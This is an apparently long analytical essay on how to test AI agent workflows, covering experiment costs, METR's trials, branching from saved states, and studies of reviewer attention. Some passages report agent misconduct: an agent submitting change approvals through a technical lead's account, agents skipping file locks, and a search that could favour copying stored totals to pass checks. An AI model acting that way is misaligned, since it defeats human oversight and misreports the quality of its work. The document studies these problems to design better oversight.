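These sums would stop most universities and any invoicing company from running such comparisons, but not an AI developer. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 of model calls a day in October, at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The whole $87,544 comparison equals about 36 days of the median researcher's use, or less than four days at the 90th percentile. So the companies that run the most agents must have other reasons for not publishing such comparisons.

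### Few long tasks, and fewer with an agreed score

METR (2026) noted in March that only five of the 228 tasks in its suite took people 16 hours or more, and none took more than 30. It did not extend the suite until November 2026. If a workflow succeeds on three of five tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 23% to 88%. Repeating the five tasks narrows the interval for those five but gives little information about other long tasks. METR adds that its results depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length.

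The strongest models could also do nearly all the tasks in the suite, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because too few tasks were beyond the model. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the longer tasks that METR added in November are estimates.

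METR needs to know how long each task takes a person, but a comparison of two workflows can use any long task whose result can be scored. Lyu and colleagues could let agents work for up to 20 hours because the agents were rebuilding an existing program, so their output could be checked against the original. The port can be checked the same way. Most long work has no such reference, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* observes that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained.

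Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. All of them could be scored by a program, none involved other agents, and few involved scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. These differences matter especially for studying workflows, because a task without other agents can't test a handoff between them, and saved states and approvals will look like a waste of money when mistakes do little harm.

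Open-ended work is also hard to test because people may disagree about whether it was done well. Lee notes that goals can also change halfway through. METR's staff judged evaluations that models had designed, and all of them failed. When every result is a failure, the scores can't show which of two workflows is better. Naam argues that mechanical scoring therefore pushes benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, and the same pressure applies to experiments on workflows.

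### Human reviewers are harder to test

Human reviewers have to be paid, and their judgments change as they tire and remember earlier runs, whereas a test script gives the same result every time at almost no cost. If the company compared two review schedules over 706 runs, with four reviews per run, it would need 2,824 reviews. At $50 each, they would cost $141,200, more than the runs themselves. A reviewer who has found the rounding mistake once will look for it the next time, so the experiment would also need a steady supply of new reviewers who know about invoicing.

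Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that the field has made this worse by choice. Researchers mostly measure whether an agent can finish a standalone task by itself, then build harder tasks, and more elaborate harnesses to score better on them. A final pass or fail doesn't record how the agent and the person came to understand each other. There is also very little open data on conversations between developers and coding agents, so outsiders can't study the question from records either.

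It is a position paper and doesn't measure how much harm this neglect does. But its description fits the best comparisons of workflows. Fan and colleagues had no human reviewers, and Lyu and colleagues told their agents that nobody would answer questions. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how often a person's verdict on an agent's work is correct. To plan reviews, the invoicing company needs a similar number, the chance that a reviewer notices an existing error.

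Such experiments are possible. Anthropic's test of permission prompts used 1,053 paid participants. But each of them only had to notice one dangerous command in a coding session, which is far easier to set up than having people review six hours of someone else's work.

### Results that expire

By the time an experiment ends, its results may apply only to an old model. Anthropic treats each part of a harness as an assumption about something the model can't do alone, and such assumptions go out of date. The context resets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed were unnecessary one model later. Osmani (2026) says in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a whole class of code he wrote six months earlier to handle the same weakness is now "dead code".

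There is little controlled evidence of this. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) gave four models 156 banking cases each under five harnesses and checked whether they followed the rules of conduct. The choice of harness made a significant difference with deepseek-v4-flash (p = 0.003) but no detectable difference with its successor, deepseek-v4.1-flash (p = 0.92). Obsolescence within a single version could explain this, but a significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that the two models differ. A direct test of whether the effect of the harness varied across all four models gave p = 0.07.

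The cost of an experiment is also harder to recover when its result soon goes out of date. Suppose a successful run is worth $1,000 more to the company than a failed one. A workflow that succeeds 10 percentage points more often earns an extra $100 per run on average, so the $87,544 comparison pays for itself after about 875 runs. If the result stays valid for six months, that means nearly five runs a day. A vendor with thousands of customers reaches this number almost at once, but a company with one program to port never does. The calculation also assumes that the new workflow is better, which nobody knows before paying for the test.

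### Too many changes at once

Published cases rarely differ in only one respect, so they can seldom make up for the lack of experiments. Between building its game-maker and its music program, Anthropic changed the model and the harness structure, added instructions for building AI features, and asked for a different kind of program. With two settings each, these four factors have 16 possible combinations, and Anthropic's two cases cover only two. Cursor's comparison kept the task and models the same but replaced most of the harness.

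Changing one thing at a time doesn't fully solve this, because the effect of one part can depend on the others. In the banking study, qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models when a reviewer checked its work, with 93.6% of cases correct, but the least compliant when it could consult the bank's policy only through a search tool, with 82.1%. *Identical Runs, Different Results* found that the ranking of coding agents reversed when the model changed, and that one agent gained over twice as much as the rest from a model upgrade. Those results come from one task, but *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on harnesses for small models, cites a 66-configuration study in which the ranking of frontier models also reversed between harnesses.

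Training gives researchers one more thing to control for. Companies train their models inside particular harnesses, according to Osmani, so a model may do well with a certain tool only because it was trained with it. Familiarity is not always decisive, however. Osmani also cites a case in which Opus 4.6 scored far higher on command-line tasks in a custom harness than in Claude Code, its maker's own product.

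If the answer depends on which model is paired with which harness, each combination needs its own test. Four models and five harnesses make 20 combinations, and running each one 353 times at $124 per run would cost about $875,000.

### Who holds the logs

The companies that sell agents have the best records of long runs, including the failed ones, and outsiders see what the companies release. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a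 company whose cooperation it depends on.

That study was about the pace of research, but the same motive applies to workflows. An effective workflow gives a company an advantage over its competitors, so the company may keep good results private as well as embarrassing ones. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Naam found that Anthropic had released less detailed data on real use than OpenAI or Google.

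Even honest reports can mislead if teams publish only their successes. Suppose twenty teams each try a new component that makes no difference, so their runs succeed 60% of the time with or without it. Each team does one run with the component and one without. In 24% of cases (0.6 × 0.4), the run with the component succeeds and the other fails. If only those teams write about it, readers will find about five reports, all describing an improvement.

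Vendors do publish some failures. OpenAI reports that its agents still fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks. Cursor described four designs it abandoned, and Anthropic admits that its first attempt to simplify its harness couldn't match the original, but both companies were explaining how they reached a design that worked. Reports of long runs that failed and were never fixed are much rarer. The clearest example is the pair of rejected research papers, which came from researchers who had set out to test agents, not from a vendor.

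Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of any of the well-known long runs. Willison tested Cursor's browser, but not whether the same workflow would produce a working browser again. The closest thing is Kirgis and colleagues' second run of one of their own research projects, which shows how much a single repeat can add.

### Whether better models will make testing pointless

All of this would matter less if the next models didn't need a workflow. Osmani argues against the idea that they won't, which he calls the "just wait for GPT-6" narrative, but he doesn't name anyone who holds it, and few people seem to defend it in print without qualification. Anthropic accepts part of it, since it expects certain problems to disappear when a new model arrives.

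The best evidence for this view is *Beyond the Model* (2026), which compared elaborate harnesses with a very light one, mini-SWE-agent, on repairs to existing software. With weaker models, the elaborate harnesses led by 9.6 and 13.6 points. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one of them, SWE-agent, led by about four points. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that an instruction that had helped GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference to two newer models.

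Part of this shrinkage comes from measuring gains in percentage points, because a model that already succeeds more often has fewer failures to prevent. *HarnessCompass* (2026) developed a harness with GPT-5.4 and then used it unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harness raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 51.8% to 61.0% and Sonnet's from 70.0% to 73.8%. Sonnet gained less than half as many points, but the harness reduced failures by 19% for GPT-5.4 and 13% for Sonnet, a much smaller gap.

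A company also can't safely assume that a part of a workflow is useless just because removing it does no harm at first. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), removing the exit gate, a check before the agent may finish, didn't hurt a small model's performance on the development tasks, but on new tasks the share of runs that delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%. Some parts also don't make up for any weakness in the model. Even a better model can't work out from the code whether the company wants its old bugs reproduced, or who has the authority to approve a payment.

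Anthropic and Osmani argue instead that the tasks that benefit from structure get harder as models improve. Anthropic's evaluator became unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably, but it still found missing features in the music program. Osmani expects agents that work for several days to need rules about what to remember and evaluators to judge the design of what they build. Guo and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that training puts more of the planning and checking into the model, which changes the harness's job without eliminating it. Structure also still helps some current models. In *Harness^2* (2026), an improved harness raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 72.4 to 80.8 on a set of office, coding and web tasks, and removing any group of components lowered the score.

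Anthropic's claim rests only on one engineer's experience with a few runs, and both Anthropic and the people who build harnesses for a living would like it to be true. *Harness^2* tested its components on one model, so it doesn't show what would happen with a better one. *Beyond the Model* offers some indirect support for the claim. Within a series of models, the benefit of a complex harness didn't always decline smoothly as the models got stronger, apparently because the weakest couldn't use it and the strongest didn't need it. If so, a strong model should benefit again on a harder task, much as a middling model does on an easier one.

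In that case, it would be more useful to test whether an evaluator helps most when the model alone succeeds about half the time than to test whether it helps Opus 4.6. A result about Opus 4.6 goes out of date when the model is replaced, but the more general result might still apply, because the company can measure that success rate again for each new model.

### Whether other fields already have the answers

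Another objection is that much of this knowledge already exists. Engineers have spent decades working out how to divide work between machines that can fail, managers have done the same for people, and manufacturers have learned how to inspect goods without examining every item. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes distributed computing as a foundation for designing teams of agents. In its experiments, teams with tasks assigned in advance sped up roughly as the classic laws of computing predict. Teams that organised themselves ran into familiar problems of distributed computing, including conflicting versions, time lost to messages, and waiting for the slowest member.

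The best known of those laws, Amdahl's, shows how much such theory can offer. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n workers can finish the job at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one. If a fifth of the port has to happen in sequence, eight agents are at most 3.3 times as fast as one and 64 agents 4.7 times. No number of agents reaches five. The company can learn this without paying for a single run, and Cursor might have lost less time to its locks and its slowest workers if it had started from such results.

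However, agents break some of the assumptions behind the theory. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that many classical methods rely on each process responding to the same input in the same way, while a language model's response is partly random. Programs also exchange messages in a fixed format, so a message is either right or wrong, whereas agents write in ordinary language, and the meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. If one agent writes that prices are "stored precisely", the next may report that they are "stored to the cent", and a third may drop the extra digits. Cursor's locks failed partly for a similar reason, since a lock only works if every process acquires it before changing the file, and some agents did not.

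The older fields also can't supply the numbers that the formulas need. Young's formula takes a failure rate, and the review formula takes the rate of serious errors and the chance that a reviewer notices them. A machine's failure rate is easy to look up in its logs, but someone has to measure on real runs how often an agent makes a serious mistake and whether its evaluator tends to make the same one, because both depend on the model and the task.

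## Experiments that would test a workflow

The six designs below could supply these missing numbers and show whether one workflow beats another. They range from a study of reviewers that takes a few weeks to comparisons that only an AI developer or a well-funded institute could afford. Most need a pool of different but similar assignments, because if the company ported one invoicing program a hundred times, it would learn mainly about that program. A hundred or so old business programs with stored inputs and outputs would be enough.

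### What to measure

All six designs should record the same set of outcomes, including more than success. If success were the only outcome measured, a workflow in which an engineer sits beside the agent all night would probably score best.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A fixed script scores the result on cases that the agents never saw | The cases miss part of the job |
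| False passes | Count results that the workflow accepted and the hidden cases reject, as a share of all runs and of accepted results | A workflow that rejects everything has none |
| Human minutes | Time each review, and add the time people spend writing to agents | Logs miss silent reading |
| Cost | Add up model calls and machines for every run | Teams leave out failed and abandoned runs |
| Later defects | After three months, someone who doesn't know which workflow was used audits every result in the same way | Without an equal audit, closely watched work shows more defects |
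| Actions outside the assignment | Compare files and permissions before and after the run, and check outgoing requests against the specification | A file comparison alone misses an email |
| Understanding | A week later, the person responsible answers prepared questions and makes a small change without an agent | People who expect the test study for it |

For the port, the questions that test understanding might include what the program does with a unit price of $0.0125 and which files a new tax rate would affect.

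The time a person spends is harder to measure when they run several agents at once. In a note on estimating time savings from agent logs, METR (2026) divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person wrote to three agents during it. This works for ordinary use, but a reviewer can read code for half an hour without typing, so studies of code review also need a timer.

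The team should also make sure that a recorded approval came from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of 263 merges under this rule, 71 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

### When a component's effect can be isolated

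According to *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026), ablating a component only makes sense if the harness can call it separately, outside the text that the model uses for several jobs. An evaluator with its own context meets this condition, because the team can switch it off without changing what the worker reads. A sentence in the worker's prompt such as "check each result carefully" doesn't meet it, because deleting the sentence may also change how the agent plans and writes code. The experiment would then measure everything the sentence affects, not just checking.

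Jung and Son built a program for a noisy version of the game Battleship in four layers and played 54 games with each. They named win rate as the main measure before presenting any results. The program won 50% of games with only a running estimate of where the ships were. Adding a planning layer, which didn't call a language model, raised this to 74%. They describe the two 95% intervals as not overlapping, but the intervals overlap slightly (37–63% and 61–84%). A simple test that treats the games as independent still gives p = 0.01.

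The third layer let the program revise its strategy during a game. It won 56% of games with revision on and 57% with it off. Both are well below the second layer's 74%, so something other than revision must have changed between the two layers. The program also asked only eight questions a game, down from twelve. The effect of revision is therefore measured by comparing on with off within the third layer, rather than by comparing layers. *AgenticSTS* (2026), which compares five versions of a game-playing agent, gives the same warning about its own results, because one of its steps changes both the prompt and a filter on hints.

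*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires an ablation to keep the model, prompt, tasks, token budget, harness version and scoring the same. To control for the information itself when testing a progress file, it recommends a third group of sessions that receive the raw record of earlier work. If these sessions do as well as those given the progress file, the information helped but writing it up added nothing.

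Some components can't be removed. Zheng and colleagues left execution memory on in all four versions of OneDayAgent because runs without it overflowed or lost their state and couldn't finish. To test such a component, the team has to compare two forms of it.

### Six designs

| Question | What to randomise | Conditions | Main outcomes | Approximate size | Result that would change practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
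| Do unit size, saved state and checks matter, and do they depend on each other? | Runs, within each assignment | All eight combinations of two settings each | Success, false passes, cost | 89 assignments, 712 runs | Checks add 10 points and small units add nothing: enlarge the units and pay for checks |
| Which policy is better from this point on? | Copies of a saved run | Two policies, such as compaction and a context reset | Success and cost of the rest of the run | 194 pairs | Resets succeed 10 points more often: use them between units |
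| When should a person look? | Runs, within each reviewer | Plan only, fixed intervals, agent-requested, end only | Success, false passes, understanding | 420 runs, 35 reviewers | Fixed intervals beat end-only review by 20 points: stop saving all review for the end |
| How much do reviewers miss as volume grows? | Reviewers | 20, 40 or 80 changes in two hours | Planted errors found, false alarms | 78 reviewers | The catch rate falls from 50% to 30%: cap the volume |
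| Does a workflow help whole teams over months? | The date on which each team starts | Old workflow, then new | Success, later defects, human minutes, understanding | 12 teams, 1,200 assignments | Success rises without more human minutes or later defects: adopt it everywhere |
| How long does a finding last? | Copies of a saved run, on each new model | The same two policies every time | Change in the difference between them | About 385 pairs per model | The gain disappears after one model: retest at every upgrade |

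### Three factors in one experiment

The first experiment has a factorial design, which means it tests every combination of its three settings. Units are either small (one kind of invoice) or large (a whole group of modules). The harness either keeps only the latest state or saves a tested state after each unit, which the agent can return to. The evaluator checks either only the finished program or every unit as well. Each of the 89 assignments goes through all eight combinations once, in random order and with the same spending limit. Every result is scored in the same way, using the hidden cases.

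Half of the 712 runs use small units and half use large ones, so all of them contribute to the comparison of unit sizes. They also divide evenly by saved state and by checks. Each comparison has 356 runs on each side, about the number needed to detect a rise in success from 60% to 70%. Testing the three factors in separate experiments would take 2,118 runs. At $124 a run, the factorial experiment would cost about $88,000.

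It can also show whether one factor changes the effect of another, which separate experiments can't. Saved states, for example, may be useful only if a check detects the mistake early enough to return to one. The estimate of how much one factor changes another's effect has twice the standard error of the estimate of a factor's average effect, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many runs. With 712 runs, the team would detect only large changes of this kind.

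OneDayAgent's 2 by 2 test had this structure but no repeated runs. Repeating a random quarter of the runs would show how much results differ between runs with the same setup.

### Branching from a saved state

A full run spends much of its time reaching the decision the team wants to study. With branching, the team saves the run just before that decision, restores two copies and continues each under a different policy. Both copies start with the same code, mistakes and history, so their results tend to be more alike than those of two separate runs.

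Pairs in which both copies succeed or both fail don't show which policy is better. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on d, the share of pairs that disagree, and δ, the difference in success rates:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

Suppose 25% of pairs disagree and the difference is 10 points. This means that only the new policy succeeds in 17.5% of pairs and only the old one in 7.5%. Then

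n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)² / 0.01 = 194

If the runs in each pair branch exactly halfway, 194 pairs require 194 first halves and 388 second halves, or the equivalent of 291 full runs. At $124 per full run, that would cost about $36,000, compared with nearly $88,000 for the 706 runs in the unpaired comparison.

How many runs pairing saves depends on how often the two copies' results agree. If 15% of pairs disagree, 116 pairs are enough. If the results are unrelated, with success rates of 60% and 70%, 46% of pairs will disagree and the team will need 359 pairs, about as many as the runs it would need per version without pairing. A pilot of 30 pairs would give a rough estimate of d, the share of pairs that disagree. Detecting a smaller difference of 5 points still takes 782 pairs if 25% of them disagree.

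Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) used branching in *When to Forget* to test whether an agent still needs a record of its failures. In one case, an agent choosing courses had six failed attempts in its history. It continued from the same saved point five times with the full record, five times with a summary of it, and five times with the record deleted. At step 15, it succeeded only with the full record. At step 27, the summary worked as well as the full record and saved 1,908 tokens, but with the record deleted, the agent took twelve steps to recover instead of two.

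The record and its summary were identical at both points, so the answer depended on when the run branched. The team should choose several branch points before seeing any results and report each one separately. It should also count the tokens used over the whole continuation. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, always summarising the failures used about 9,500 more tokens than keeping them, even where both versions succeeded, and the success rate fell from 96% to 82%.

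The 194 pairs should come from 194 different runs, preferably on different assignments, because two branch points in the same run don't give two independent pairs. Chen and colleagues treat the task as the independent unit for this reason. With only 89 assignments, some pairs would share an assignment, so the team should plan for more than 194 pairs.

The restored copies also have to match the run they came from. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored saved states on a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program made the decisions, so any difference had to come from the restoration or the random failures. Copies of the same state agreed with each other in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved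 states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Adding that position removed all the differences.

None of these differences changed the final score, and nobody has measured whether they would matter with a model making the decisions. To validate a restoration, the team should still compare restored copies with original runs that continue under the same policy, not just with each other. Model providers often can't reproduce a response exactly, so the team has to compare success rates over many runs. In the main experiment, both branches should be restored copies, so that the effect of restoring isn't mixed up with the effect of the policy.

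For the port, the saved state must include uncommitted files, databases and running programs as well as the agent's history. Email and payment services must be simulated, since two copies might otherwise charge the same customer. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) points out that branching from a saved state isn't enough to establish what caused a difference in results. The team also has to state how it assigned policies to copies, how many times it repeated each policy, and what else might have differed between the copies.

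Branching is especially useful for problems that occur late or rarely. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) describes a bank of saved states collected from 16,384 simulated game worlds. Policies that resumed from these states reached the target floor about 35 times as often as those that started from the beginning. A company could build a similar bank of ports, each saved just before the agents join the modules. The company could not use this bank to learn about planning, because every saved run would already have a plan.

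### When reviewers look

The third design compares four review schedules and, to keep the comparison fair, should give every run the same amount of a reviewer's time, say 60 minutes. Under the first schedule, the reviewer spends all of it on the plan. The second has four 15-minute reviews at fixed intervals, the third has reviews only when the agent requests them, and the fourth reserves the full hour for the finished work. Each of 35 reviewers handles twelve different assignments, three under each schedule, in random order.

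The 420 runs are enough to compare three review schedules with end-only review, looking in each case for a rise from 60% to 80%. The threshold is stricter because three comparisons give three chances of a false finding. The runs would cost about $52,000 and the reviewers $42,000 at $100 an hour. This design can't detect a 10-point difference, but if the schedule matters less than that, a company can reasonably choose whichever suits its staff.

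Review time will be difficult to equalise across the schedules. A plan may take only 20 minutes to read, and an agent may never ask for help. The team should set the same maximum for each schedule, record the minutes used, and compare the schedules as assigned, regardless of how much time each used. It would be useful to learn that plan-only review does as well as the others in a third of the time.

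The agent also needs a rule for when to ask a person, or the experiment will mostly measure the model's habits. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes that the agent look for ambiguities before it carries out a plan, and ask about any unresolved choice with serious consequences before starting work that depends on it. The paper also proposes that the agent review its own results after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. That threshold is far too low for calling in a person during a 12-hour run, but the rule about consequential choices could be used unchanged. The team should also set a time limit for the reviewer's answers, perhaps 30 minutes, and specify whether the agent waits for them.

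Reviewers should record code review and action approval separately. In the developer survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), people who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more of the agents' actions without looking closely. This association appeared in 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action. Greater autonomy was not associated with more safeguards in any of 110 combinations. The results are self-reported and the correlations were modest, but they suggest that someone who reviews code carefully may still approve a dangerous command.

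### What reviewers catch

Records of ordinary reviews can't show how much reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many errors there were. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have improved.

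Planted errors help to separate these explanations. The team takes finished changes that it has already checked thoroughly and inserts mistakes into copies of them, such as Go's default rounding, a missing surcharge, a function that does nothing or a deleted test. Each group of reviewers gets two hours to review a pile of 20, 40 or 80 changes. The team compares the groups on five errors that appear in every pile. Larger piles contain extra planted errors in proportion to their size, so that errors don't become rarer as volume grows.

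Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 30% would take about 91 scored errors in each group if results were independent. But results from the same reviewer will be correlated, since a careful reviewer tends to catch several errors. If each reviewer sees five errors and the correlation between any two of their results is 0.1, each group needs 40% more errors, or 128, and so 26 reviewers. Three groups need 78 reviewers and 156 hours of their time. At $100 an hour, that costs about $15,600, with no spending on new agent runs.

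Reviewers should know that a session may contain planted errors, but not how many or where. This will probably make them more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate is likely too high, though its decline as review volume grows may be more reliable. The team should also count how many correct changes each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

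### What METR's trials teach about real teams

Another difficulty with experiments on real work is that participants can choose which tasks to include. In METR's first trial of developer productivity, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant reported holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large open-ended ones.

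METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both intervals include zero (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, for several reasons:

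- Recruitment became harder because more developers refused to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.
- Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them.
- People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task took, since they worked on something else while they waited.

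METR's note on agent logs adds that a trial in which people do one task at a time may understate the benefit of AI. The note covers 5,305 sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026, and estimates that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The person with the largest saving averaged 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR treats the savings as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity, partly because people give agents work that they otherwise wouldn't do. Data from seven people also can't show whether running several agents caused the larger saving.

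A company can avoid some of these problems by comparing two ways of using agents, since fewer people will refuse either one. It should also take tasks from the team's list of planned work before anyone knows which workflow each task will get. When people run several agents at once, it should measure the total minutes they work and the work they finish over a week instead of the time per task.

### Introducing a workflow team by team

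METR has considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Staggered introduction also makes an effect harder to detect because it compares larger groups, but teams have less reason to refuse because they all eventually get the new workflow.

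For example, twelve teams could all use the old workflow for two months. Three randomly chosen teams would then switch to the new one, followed by another three every two months. The experiment would end after ten months, when the last three teams had used the new workflow for two months. For the middle six months, some teams would be using the old workflow and others the new one, so a better model or a busy season would affect both groups. In a simple company-wide before-and-after comparison, the effects of such changes would be mistaken for effects of the workflow.

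If each team completes 20 assignments in every two-month period, the experiment covers 1,200 assignments. A standard calculation for this design gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points in the success rate, if 5% of the variation lies between teams and each team's standing relative to the others stays stable. Adding teams would improve those odds more than adding assignments per team. The company should analyse teams by the workflow they were meant to use, because the new workflow may work worst for the teams that ignore it.

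Of the six designs, only staggered introduction follows real responsibility over months, so it is the best one for measuring later defects and understanding. Each audit should come three months after the assignment, even for the last assignments, which extends the study to 13 months.

### Repeating the comparison on new models

The METR participant warned that citing the 2025 result three months later would be a mistake. A team could find out how quickly a result about workflows goes out of date by repeating one branching experiment on each new model, with the same assignments, policies and scoring. Each model has to produce the first half of its own runs, because otherwise a new model would be continuing its predecessor's work.

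With 194 pairs per model, the 95% interval for the change between two models extends about ten points either way, so the experiment might well fail to detect that a policy had lost its whole 10-point advantage. Detecting such a loss with 80% probability takes about 385 pairs per model, which cost roughly $72,000 at the same prices. The team should also rerun some pairs on the old model, if it is still available, in case the difference comes from a change in the harness or the tools.

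The assignments should range from easy to very hard. If the new model succeeds on nearly all of them, any policy will appear to have stopped helping. The range also lets the team test whether an evaluator helps most on assignments that the model alone completes about half the time.

An experiment on branching can use the test that Fan and colleagues used to compare harnesses. They paired results by task, ran an exact test on the pairs whose results differed, and adjusted for the number of comparisons. With 500 tasks, this detected a difference of 3.6 points for one model. With 89 tasks, only some differences of ten points were statistically significant.

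### Letting software search for a workflow

A team could also have software try many workflows and keep the best. One method, the contextual bandit, takes its name from a gambler choosing between slot machines. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *CB-Orchestrator*, first generated a pool of workflows and then trained a program to choose one for each question. During training, the program chose the workflow with the highest value of

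predicted answer quality + α × uncertainty

where α determines how readily it tries workflows that it knows little about. On four sets of maths and programming problems, it averaged 81.4%, which was 1.6 points better than the best earlier method. It needed 500 or 1,200 training rounds per set. At $124 a run, 1,200 rounds would cost about $149,000.

The program was rewarded only for the quality of the answer, with no account taken of human minutes, false passes or later defects. A team could instead reward something like the net value of a result, but delay would be a harder problem, since an error in a tax rule may not appear until an audit. Short problems also provide no incentive to use handoffs, saved states or reviews, so the search may produce an excellent way to combine three model calls but no guidance on running an agent overnight.

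Other systems revise a workflow repeatedly. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent improved programs for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games over 725 iterations. The programs came first in a competition whose rating rewarded only a player's own payoff. The final bargaining program demanded 55% for itself whenever its opening rule applied, and it learned to reject low offers. This suited the rating but might not suit a company that wants lasting agreements with its suppliers. Similarly, if a port were rewarded for the share of visible invoices that matched, a search could favour a workflow whose agents copied the stored totals.

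Fu and colleagues say that their record doesn't isolate the effect of any single revision on the rating, and that measuring the gains will take controlled comparisons. Choosing the best of many workflows also overstates how good it is. Suppose a team tries 20 workflows, each with a true success rate of 60%, and runs each one 20 times. By chance alone, the best one will succeed in about 80% of its runs. Search is a good way to find candidates, but the team should test the winner on new, long assignments against the workflow it already uses.

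### What a small team can do

A small team can start by logging every run, including those it abandons. Each entry should record the assignment, the versions of the specification, model and harness, the workflow, the cost, the minutes people spent on it, whether the workflow accepted the result, and what the hidden check found. The team adds defects to the entry as they appear. After 20 runs without a false pass, the team still can't rule out a false-pass rate of up to 14%, because a workflow with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 20 runs (0.86^20).

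Next, the team can compare two workflows by matching assignments in pairs by size and kind, then tossing a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the new workflow. This is better than strict alternation, which is easy to predict, so someone might save a difficult assignment for the workflow they favour. Before the first run, the team should write down the main outcome, the number of pairs and what result would make it switch. It shouldn't stop early just because the new workflow is ahead.

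*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a pilot of about the right size. AI models from another provider reviewed 20 pieces of work by coding agents, and checkers who didn't know where the findings came from compared them with the code. Some reviews found serious problems. A separate test of the software showed that a cancelled review could still count as completed, so it's worth comparing a few log entries with what actually happened.

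With 20 pairs, only a very large difference will be convincing. If the two workflows get different results in a quarter of the pairs, only about five pairs will favour either one. Even if all five favour the new workflow, two equally good workflows would produce a five-to-nil split, in one direction or the other, 6% of the time. For a six-to-nil split, the figure is 3%. But ten companies that each ran 20 pairs under the same written plan and shared their logs would have 200 pairs.
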